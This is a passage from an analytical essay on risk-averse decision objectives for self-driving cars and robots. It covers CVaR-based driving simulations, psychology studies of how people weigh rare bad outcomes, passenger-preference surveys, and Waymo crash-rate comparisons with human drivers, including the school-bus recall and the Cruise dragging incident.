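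Liu and colleagues compared this drone with versions that kept α fixed at values from 0.1 to 1. They ran the comparison in simulated spaces with 2, 6 or 12 obstacles, and also flew a real drone. With two obstacles, every version usually reached the goal. They found that the most effective risk level differed from state to state and that the adaptive drone balanced speed and safety better than either the risk-neutral or risk-averse versions.

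However, the formula bases caution on how much the danger has grown since the start, so a drone that takes off in a dangerous spot flies less cautiously there than if it had arrived from open space. The formula also responds only to the spread of returns that the drone has learned to expect. In surroundings unlike its training, that spread may be small because the drone hasn't learned about the danger, and α would then stay high.

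Precommitted CVaR makes an agent take more risk after bad luck, while this rule makes the drone more cautious when its prospects become more uncertain. That caution may be better for an aircraft among obstacles, but the rule doesn't maximize the CVaR of the whole flight. Liu and colleagues justify the rule by its results instead of deriving it from an objective.

### How a cautious car gets stuck

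In the altered merges, a driver that never merges returns 0 every time, whereas a crash returns −50, so staying put avoids the worst outcomes. The α = 0.02 driver crashed once in 600 trials. That crash makes up a twelfth of the worst 2% of its trials, and the rest of that tail is zeros, so its CVaR at the 2% level is about −4. DDPG crashed in more than 2% of trials, so its CVaR is −50. Staying put was therefore consistent with the objective. On a real highway, a car that stops at the end of a merging lane is a hazard, but these rewards don't account for that.

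A risk-averse car can also get stuck by repeatedly putting off crossing. Bernhard and colleagues tested a second risk measure, the Wang measure from insurance pricing, which for a normal distribution amounts to subtracting a fixed number of standard deviations (here 0.2) from the mean. In three of the four layouts, it reduced crashes about as much as CVaR did. In the fourth, the platoon junction, the car failed to cross within the 14-second limit in all 10,000 runs.

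Aversion to crashing doesn't explain this well. With Bernhard and colleagues' rewards and discounting, waiting for the full 14 seconds returns about −97 and crossing after 7 seconds returns about −66. An agent choosing between those two should cross unless its chance of crashing exceeds about 16%. The risk-neutral car crashed in only 1.15% of these runs, and the Wang measure gives a crash with that probability less than twice its ordinary weight, which is still far below 16%.

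A likelier cause is how the car evaluates waiting. Because it trained as a risk-neutral driver, it values one more wait as if it will then enter the road at the next suitable moment. When that moment comes, it applies the risk measure again and still rates waiting above entering. Gagne and Dayan describe this kind of plan reversal. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that applying a risk measure only after training can make decisions inconsistent over time, but they accept this because the car can then change its risk setting on the road without retraining.

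A third way to get stuck comes from the forecast and can happen at any risk level. Suppose a robot has to cross a crowded hall. It predicts separately where each person might walk, and the area each person might occupy grows the further ahead it predicts. Soon these areas cover the hall, every path looks unsafe, and the robot stops. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. People get through such crowds because everyone makes a little room for everyone else, which the robot's forecast leaves out. Predicting each person's path more precisely doesn't solve the problem in a dense crowd, because there might be no way through if nobody made room.

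The merge rewards illustrate how a wrong forecast differs from a strict objective. Suppose a late merge would end in a crash 30% of the time if no other driver made room. A car that assumes no one will make room forecasts an average return of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 50 = −11.5, so it waits at every risk level, even α = 1. But if 98% of the drivers who would otherwise hit it brake in time, the crash probability is really 0.6%, and the average return from merging is 4.67. With this correct forecast, a car merges if α is above 0.066, so it still waits at α = 0.05. Because both cars wait, an observer can't tell from their behavior whether a car needs a better forecast or a higher α.

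Relying on other drivers to brake is also risky. A car that assumes 98% of them will brake in time expects a 0.6% chance of a crash when it merges, but if only 80% do, the chance is 6%.

Some risk-averse planners make the same assumption as the freezing robot. In *A Risk-Averse Preview-based Q-Learning Algorithm*, Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares (2021) divide the road ahead into a grid and use sensor data to estimate how likely each cell is to be occupied. Their planner then simulates trips through the grid and learns a route from them, so it needs no trial and error on the road. It scores routes with the entropic risk measure. A separate check detects when a plan has become unworkable and triggers a new one, which happened four seconds into their 12-second highway test.

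In that test, Mazouchi and colleagues supplied the occupancy probabilities in advance, so the other cars' expected movements didn't depend on what the planner chose. In dense traffic, such a planner can rate every cell ahead as too risky even when another driver would have made room for it.

Their main evidence for the benefit of risk aversion is that, over ten runs, the planned positions varied much less than those of a risk-neutral planner. They argue that greater variation raises the risk of entering an unsafe state. But a car can follow the same dangerous line every time, so low variation doesn't show that it is safe. The planner also used a discount factor of 0.3 per step of 0.2 seconds, so a penalty two seconds ahead counts for about six millionths of an immediate one. Only an enormous penalty would make the planner respond to a hazard that far away.

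### Whether simulated traffic reacts to a cautious car

The disadvantages of driving cautiously on a real road depend partly on how other people respond. They may cut into a wide gap, lose patience behind a car that hesitates, or wave it through. The simulations include little of this behavior.

In the Driving Game, the leader chooses its actions without regard to the car behind, and there is no third car to take the space between them. Tang and colleagues' simulator gives each of the other cars one of three behaviors when it appears: yielding to the learning car, ignoring it or accelerating when near it. In the left-turn task, none yield, 80% ignore the learning car and 20% accelerate. In the merge task, 20% yield and 40% accelerate. Other traffic can therefore react to the learning car, but a long hesitation by that car doesn't turn a yielding driver into an impatient one. Bernhard and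 colleagues likewise fix each driver's type for the whole episode.

The two kinds of traffic still allow a rough test of how other drivers' reactions affect the cautious car. CVaR added 0.16 seconds to the average crossing time when every driver was aggressive, and 1.03 seconds when half of the episodes had passive drivers who would brake. The cautious car crashed less in the mixed traffic than in the aggressive traffic (0.70% versus 1.18%), but it crossed more slowly, even though more drivers were willing to stop for it. Their willingness to brake is of limited use to a car that can't tell which drivers will do so. A human driver in that position often edges forward to see whether the other car slows down.

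Cut-ins would reduce the benefit of a wide gap without necessarily removing it. In the invented following-distance example, suppose another car cuts in on 20% of wide-gap trips and each cut-in has a 0.5% chance of causing a crash. The wide gap then has a crash probability of 0.1% instead of zero. Its average return falls from 4 to about 3.5, and its CVaR at the 5% level falls from 4 to about −6, still far better than the −92 for close following. A simulator without cut-ins would omit this loss, which would be larger on a crowded road, where drivers cut in more often.

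## How people weigh rare bad outcomes

In the driving simulations, the researchers chose the risk level themselves, and the results depended heavily on their choice. A designer could instead find out how people weigh rare bad outcomes and make the machine do the same. Psychologists have studied this mostly with small bets, while researchers in many studies of automated cars ask about driving style.

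### Caution that looked like habit

Gagne and Dayan looked for CVaR in existing data from the two-step task, a game that psychologists use to study planning. On each trial, the participant picks one of two symbols, which leads to one screen 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. On that screen, the participant picks one of two colored squares and gets either a reward or nothing. The reward probabilities of the four squares drift, so the participant has to keep learning.

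Gagne and Dayan analyzed 792 people who completed all 200 trials. Their model estimates each square's reward probability and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty shrinks when the participant tries the square and grows when they don't. The model scores each square by the CVaR of the estimate, with α fitted to each participant.

They compared the CVaR model with a risk-neutral version by BIC, a measure of poor fit that adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. The CVaR model averaged 368.8 and the risk-neutral model 371.5. The CVaR model had the lower BIC for only 40.2% of participants, many of whom had an α below 0.2. The other participants weren't necessarily risk-neutral, because with 200 trials the CVaR model's two extra parameters add about 11 or 12 points to its BIC. Its BIC is therefore higher whenever accounting for a person's caution improves the fit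 by less than that.

Researchers who use standard models mistake some of this caution for a habit of repeating choices. Suppose a participant knows square A well and estimates its reward probability at 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They haven't tried square B for a while and estimate its reward probability at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A risk-neutral participant picks B. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, CVaR at α = 0.2 lies 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so it is 0.31 for A and 0.08 for B. A cautious participant who maximizes CVaR therefore stays with A, and a researcher who assumes risk neutrality concludes that they are repeating the worse choice out of habit.

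In one of Gagne and Dayan's simulations, the agent began with option A, which stopped giving rewards after trial 7. The risk-neutral agent switched to B on trial 10, while agents with α = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13, respectively. But risk aversion doesn't explain all of the repetition in the human data, since the model fitted worse without habit.

Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their α mixes aversion to chance with aversion to not knowing the odds. Because the rewards are binary, the second probably accounts for nearly all of it. If a square pays 1 with a known probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its CVaR is

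$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right\},$$

which never falls as $p$ rises. Apart from ties, someone averse only to chance therefore ranks the squares exactly as a risk-neutral person does. The low values of α are evidence that people avoid options they know little about, but not that they would give up average reward to avoid a known small chance of disaster. The task has no disaster in it, since the worst result is to miss a small reward.

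The data also can't show whether people reverse their plans, because fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR gave equivalent results for these participants. Gagne and Dayan suggest testing people on their grid with the lava pit, where the three approaches differ. Letting participants buy insurance against unlucky moves before they start would show whether they want to commit to a plan.

### Risks people read about and risks they experience

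In prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, suggested that this may help explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the items, although some effects were weaker.

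A later version of the theory replaces a probability $p$ with a weight. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, give one common formula:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\eta}{\big(p^\eta + (1-p)^\eta\big)^{1/\eta}}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

With η = 0.7, chosen here for illustration, a 1% crash probability gets a weight of 3.8%. If ordinary trips get the remaining weight, close following in the invented driving example scores about −9.4, so the driver keeps the wide gap. CVaR at the 5% level gives the crash a larger weight, 20%.

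The comparison reverses for very rare events, which prospect theory weights more heavily than CVaR does. CVaR at the 5% level multiplies a probability by at most 20, but the multiplier in prospect theory keeps growing as events get rarer. With η = 0.7, it passes 20 at a probability of about one in 22,000 and reaches 63 at one in a million.

Prospect theory also gives extra weight to rare good outcomes, which no mixture of CVaRs does. A person who overweights rare outcomes may therefore take a gamble that any cautious agent would refuse.

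Learning from experience can have the opposite effect. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave six choices to 100 students. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before choosing one for real payment. Each student faced three of the six choices. Four of the six were between a sure result and a gamble:

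| Sure option | Gamble | Rare outcome | Gambled after reading | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| gain 3 | 80% chance of gaining 4 | gaining nothing | 36% | 88% |
| lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| gain 3 | 10% chance of gaining 32 | gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |

When the rare outcome was bad, students who had sampled outcomes gambled more often than those who had read the odds, and when it was good, they gambled less often. In both cases, the students who had sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. Neither group behaved like an agent maximizing CVaR at the 5% level, which would take the sure option in all four rows.

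Each percentage comes from only 25 students, and losing 32 points cost 64 cents. But the gap has appeared in many later experiments. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average difference of 18.7 percentage points in choices between a safe and a risky option. Across choices whose rare outcome had a probability of 5% or less, the difference averaged 13.3 percentage points.

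Small samples explain at least part of the gap. The median student in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment pressed the buttons 15 times, or each button about seven times. Seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 10%. Averaged over the problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Other researchers have suggested that this sampling error explains the gap, but Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events for other reasons too.

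The cause makes little practical difference for crashes, because a passenger who has never been in a crash can't judge from experience how rare they are.

Many participants in the two-step task were cautious, even though they also learned from experience. They avoided options they hadn't tried lately, whereas Hertwig and colleagues' students took risks they had just sampled and often found harmless, so the findings don't conflict. Neither experiment tested automated cars, but if both tendencies carry over to them, the same person could be too nervous at first and too relaxed after many safe rides.

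A machine that copies human risk-taking would have to copy one of these patterns. Markowitz and colleagues chose the one described by prospect theory and used it to train a simulated robot to cross a crowd. Compared with a robot trained to maximize average reward, it had fewer bad outcomes and its best outcomes were only slightly worse, because it gave up a little speed for surer progress. The reward included no separate penalty for hitting a pedestrian, so a robot that collided lost only the progress it could still have made. They note that human decision-making has known shortcomings and that imitating it may be "a mere stepping stone" to something better.

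### How passengers want to be driven

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers in four simulated cars. One car drove aggressively, one defensively, and one like another student. The fourth reproduced the passenger's own driving, but the students didn't know this.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. The difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks, and when the task was changing lanes behind a slowing car, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own. The main statistical test also treats about 60 preferences as independent, although they came from 15 people, so its p-value of 0.012 overstates the evidence.

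On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. According to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021), researchers at Florida Atlantic University surveyed 352 people, most of whom wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do. Such survey answers are hard to interpret because people who misjudge how they drive can't reliably tell an engineer how much less aggressive the car should be.

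In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) try to learn a passenger's preferences during the ride by repeatedly asking which driving style the passenger prefers and adjusting the car's objective to match. They use recorded human driving to avoid trying styles that are likely to be unpleasant. So far they have tested the method only in simulation.

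*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses three invented passengers as test cases, not as models of the population. One of them, Bob, scores a ride by its speed minus penalties for acceleration and motion sickness. His score contains no term for danger, so even learning it perfectly would not show how much risk he accepts.

What people say about automated cars may also fail to predict how they behave in one. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) observed 12 people in an automated car while they did something other than drive. The participants' attitudes toward autonomous driving didn't affect how they intervened in the driving or where they looked. With only 12 people, the experiment could have detected only a strong connection, but the researchers reasonably warn that studies without field tests may be unreliable guides to behavior.

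### What a trade of time for safety would reveal

Basu and colleagues had students rate each driving style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. They didn't ask how much extra travel time the students would accept for a stated reduction in crash risk, a question more relevant to choosing α.

Even a clear answer wouldn't identify the risk level α. A passenger with 40 years left has about 21 million minutes to live, so a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens their life by 21 minutes on average. If they accept a five-minute delay to avoid that chance, they may simply be maximizing the average. If they accept an hour's delay, they may be averse to risk, or they may consider death worse than losing the remaining minutes. Their choice can't distinguish these two explanations because, for a single rare harm, lowering α has the same effect as increasing the loss.

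Higher crash probabilities could distinguish the two objectives. Someone who maximizes the average gives up more time as the probability rises, all the way to certainty, whereas someone who maximizes CVaR at the 5% level gives up more only until it reaches 5%, because crashes then fill the whole tail. Researchers couldn't run this test on a real road. They could run it with money, but people may not feel the same about losing money as about losing their lives.

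A required level of safety does not determine α either. If passengers insisted that a self-driving car have at most a tenth of a human driver's crash rate, they would be limiting the probability of a crash, as a chance constraint does. The car would still need an objective for choosing among the policies that meet the limit.

### People outside the car

A car also puts people outside it at risk. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) surveyed 1,807 people in Germany, showing them an automated car driving between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways through 99 positions. The middle position minimized the total chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

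When the cars on either side held different numbers of people, participants moved the automated car closer to the car with fewer people. They accepted a higher chance of a collision to make the deadlier collision less likely. They did mostly the same when asked to imagine themselves inside the automated car, although this raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly said the middle position was the safest for the car, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

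These answers show concern for how many people might die, but not aversion to risk. As in Thoma's example of the stumbling pedestrian, deaths are so unlikely that CVaR at the 5% level and the average favor the same choice. The participants also risked nothing themselves. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with participants who lose money whenever "their" car has a collision.

People seem to be less even-handed when a collision is unavoidable. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that what people want the car to do depends strongly on whether they take the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. A designer who surveyed only passengers could therefore get a different answer from one who surveyed pedestrians. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and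 Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choice.

Other drivers also judge automated cars by how they behave in traffic. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports a case study with 13 participants, one of whom called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless". Asked how they had responded to the other vehicles' behavior, five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to merge in front, and seven said they became more conservative. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the same car can make some drivers more cautious and others more assertive, an effect that the driving simulations largely leave out.

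Krügel and Uhl propose basing driving software on the judgments of a representative sample, or on a popular vote. They draw on contract theories of ethics, in which imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it. They add that people answer more impartially before they are in a particular traffic situation than during it. A representative sample includes the views of people outside the car, but an average answer doesn't mean that each person at risk has agreed. For example, a pedestrian who wanted more caution than the average hasn't consented to the average level.

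The question people are asked also matters. Students in Hertwig and colleagues' study made different choices depending on whether they read the odds or learned about them by sampling outcomes, so a vote on α could depend on how the ballot described the risk. Designers might get more usable answers by asking people how serious different harms are. Krügel and Uhl describe patents from Google and Waymo in which a car multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. Someone still has to set those sizes, and public judgments could inform them even if the car maximized the average outcome.

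## What the records of driverless cars show about caution

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and the difference is largest for serious injuries. The evidence is much weaker on deaths and on the delays that cautious cars can cause, and it can't show whether Waymo's cars use a risk-averse objective.

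### Crashes per mile

The comparisons all start from the same crash reports. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars, though not how far the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing.

Waymo's data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares Waymo's crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the human rate as exactly known.

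| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Front-to-rear crash with an injury | 88 | 169 | 48% (36–58%) |

The human figures come from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32%, that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74%.

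The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

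The two comparisons use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues also average over the whole urban area, while Waymo concentrates on the parts of the city its cars use. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than the lower benchmark and 90% fewer than Waymo's own, so the direction of the result is secure, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark.

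Results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues counted all the crashes that a person would report and found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, which was part of Waymo's own research. Over 56.7 million miles, they found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% interval 87–99%), and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

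Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes critics who object that the average human drives an older car and may be distracted, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. In insurance research that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference in claims. The research doesn't separate out drunk or distracted drivers, whose mileage nobody records.

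### The severe end of the distribution

Serious injuries fell more than injuries in general. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. With the human mix of severities, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%. (The true count may be above three, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown if it can't obtain the police report.)

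A designer who cares about the left tail would hope to see this pattern, but it has other possible causes. One is that many driverless cars carry nobody, which leaves fewer people to get hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect for automated driving systems (ADS) from several companies. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. For driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

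Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a good answer for injury crashes as a whole, but it doesn't explain the difference that matters for the tail, which is that serious injuries fell further than airbag deployments did.

Speed may also contribute. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Driving mostly on slow streets makes crashes less severe whatever objective the software uses. Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because neither Waymo nor the government breaks down mileage by speed limit.

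### Deaths

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. The $3/n$ limit for crash-free trips also applies to miles, because a fleet with a rate of $3/n$ fatal crashes per mile would have a chance of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of driving $n$ miles without a fatal crash.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, which gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles for its fatal-crash rate. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 such crashes on average, and a 33% chance of having none. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore compatible with a rate well above the human one.

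Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant result on deaths, so it reports them only together with serious injuries. Whether its 271.3 million miles show an improvement over human drivers depends on how many of the three crashes in that category were fatal, a number the data hub doesn't give. If none was, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. If one was, the limit is 1.7, and if two were, it is 2.3, slightly above the human rate.

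*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the more familiar national death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. This is lower than Teoh and colleagues' 2.2 partly because it includes freeways and counts deaths rather than every vehicle in a fatal crash. Showing that a fleet's death rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles would take about 273 million miles without a death.

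That calculation applies to a fleet that never has a fatal crash. A fleet only somewhat safer than human drivers will have some, and showing that it is safer then takes many more miles. If the true rate of fatal crashes were 20% below 2.2 per 100 million miles, it would take about 8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. This is 30 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

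All of these figures also assume that the rate stays constant, but Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and has expanded into new places. Several million uneventful miles in Phoenix provide little evidence about how the cars would drive on an icy road. An update can also introduce a fault into every car at once, which is the kind of shared risk that undermined the earlier fleet calculation.

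### Crashes from behind

A car that brakes early or hesitates at a junction may hit nothing and still cause a crash, because the driver behind doesn't expect it to stop. Early records suggested that automated cars had this problem. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* analyzed reports on test cars from 2014 to 2017. The most common crash was a conventional car running into the back of an automated one, and it was about twice as frequent as rear-end crashes between conventional cars.

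The IIHS results are better. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. The ratio is 0.60, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.03, so the rate for Waymos is unlikely to be much above the human rate. Waymos ran into the car in front only twice in 50 million miles, which is 91% below the human rate.

Jang measures the same imbalance without mileage data, using rear-end crashes between two vehicles. If the struck vehicles are a fair sample of traffic, the number from each group indicates how much that group drives, and the group's ratio of striking to struck vehicles indicates how often it causes such crashes. The ratio is 1 for human drivers and 0.121 (95% interval 0.05–0.23) for driverless cars, or roughly one striking car for every eight struck.

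Abrupt braking would distort this ratio. If it doubled how often other drivers hit a car from behind, the ratio would halve, although the car would be no better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. Jang argues the data don't show such a bias, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact (52% against 65%). But a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when it is hit, so the lower figure doesn't rule out abrupt braking.

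Waymo's newer figures allow a rough check on crashes that injure someone. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes. If Jang's ratio applies to them, another driver hit the Waymo from behind in about 78. Human drivers would have had 169 such crashes over the same distance, and would have been hit from behind in about half of them, or 85. The same calculation for front-to-rear crashes that set off an airbag gives about 30 of 34 for Waymo and 28 of 57 for human drivers.

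On this estimate, other drivers rear-end Waymos in injury crashes about as often as they rear-end one another. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, Waymo's rate would be more than a third higher than the human rate. The IIHS figure of 0.60 may therefore be too favorable for injury crashes. Neither estimate is close to the doubling in the early California reports.

Caution may still have led to some rear-end collisions, even though Waymo's rate matches the human rate. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with a less cautious Waymo on the same streets, which drivers might rear-end less often. The comparisons with human drivers also leave out many minor bumps. Teoh and colleagues judged that 80% of front-to-rear incidents, across all companies, were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Waymo says that both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour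 in 41% of its reported collisions, and that it can't reliably estimate a comparable figure for human drivers.

Jang's results suggest that driverless cars stop more often at junctions than human-driven cars do. When vehicles collided while crossing each other's paths, the driverless car was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles traveling the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. Jang's figures don't separate cars that may have stopped in time to soften a collision another driver caused from cars that may have stopped where nobody expected it.

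The crash reports also call for care because companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the company's account. Jang therefore calculated the ratio of 0.121 from the recorded contact points. Teoh and colleagues relied on people to read the descriptions. The company's account may also have swayed those readers, but the study counted two crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle and 13 in which it was struck, a similar ratio of 0.15.

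### Stops that cause no crash

The federal reports cover crashes, so they leave out most of the delay that a cautious car causes. A Waymo that stops in a traffic lane enters the data if another vehicle hits it, but not if it only holds up a bus or an ambulance for ten minutes. The reports also leave out hard braking that makes the driver behind swerve but not crash.

Infobae reports that some of the largest US cities are reluctant to allow Waymo partly because its cars disrupt traffic. It also reports a complaint by Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that companies' safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams and unusual failures. A car that gets stuck resembles the freezing robot, but it may look excellent on a measure that counts only crashes.

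Sometimes an operator takes precautions for its whole fleet. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Stopping during a flood cancels a limited number of trips, while driving more slowly in all weather would delay every passenger. But a suspension works only if someone recognizes the danger in time.

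Waymo seems to have moved the other way in ordinary traffic, toward bolder driving. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes a "push for more human-like driving" and links it to a public debate in San Francisco after Waymos killed a well-known neighborhood cat and hit a small dog. Neither collision shows that the bolder style was responsible, since an earlier version of the software might have hit the same animals.

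The published totals also show no sign that serious crashes became more common. The reduction in these crashes was 91% in eWeek's headline and 95% by June 2026. But these figures are cumulative and mix old and new software, so a small deterioration would take time to show up in them.

### When a cautious response goes wrong

In 2023 a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. Teoh and colleagues, citing NHTSA, write that the Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further.

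After most collisions, moving out of traffic lowers the risk of a second crash, but if a person is under the car, moving is the most dangerous thing it can do. A fixed rule to clear the road can't be right in both cases, and no choice of risk level would help a car that hasn't detected the person.

Cruise ended its driverless operations in October of that year. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash, and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programs. A grave failure can therefore be an absorbing state for an operator, so even an operator that maximizes its average profit has a reason for caution. That reason is financial, however, and is strongest for failures that attract attention.

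### School buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still repeat a dangerous mistake. US states require drivers to stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus.

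The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school, but Waymo declined. On December 5, Waymo announced a voluntary recall of about 3,000 vehicles. Good Morning America reported that all of them already had the new software.

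The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later case from January 12, 2026. A Waymo had stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the violation to the assistant's mistake.

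In this case the car first responded cautiously, by stopping and asking for help. But the safety of asking depends on the answer, which came from a person hundreds of miles away. Remote assistance makes a car less likely to get stuck, but it also adds a new way to fail, because the remote person can give a wrong answer.

These passes affect Waymo's injury rate only if someone gets hurt, and a small number of them is little evidence of how dangerous they are. Even if all 19 in Austin were harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of an injury per pass would be about 15%. Repetition also matters, because thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake.

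### What regulators and companies count as safe

Teoh and colleagues say that NHTSA set up its crash reports mainly to find defects that might require a recall. The agency can act on one dangerous behavior even if a fleet's average crash rate is low, as the school bus recall illustrates. A regulator that looked only at the average might have had no reason to intervene.

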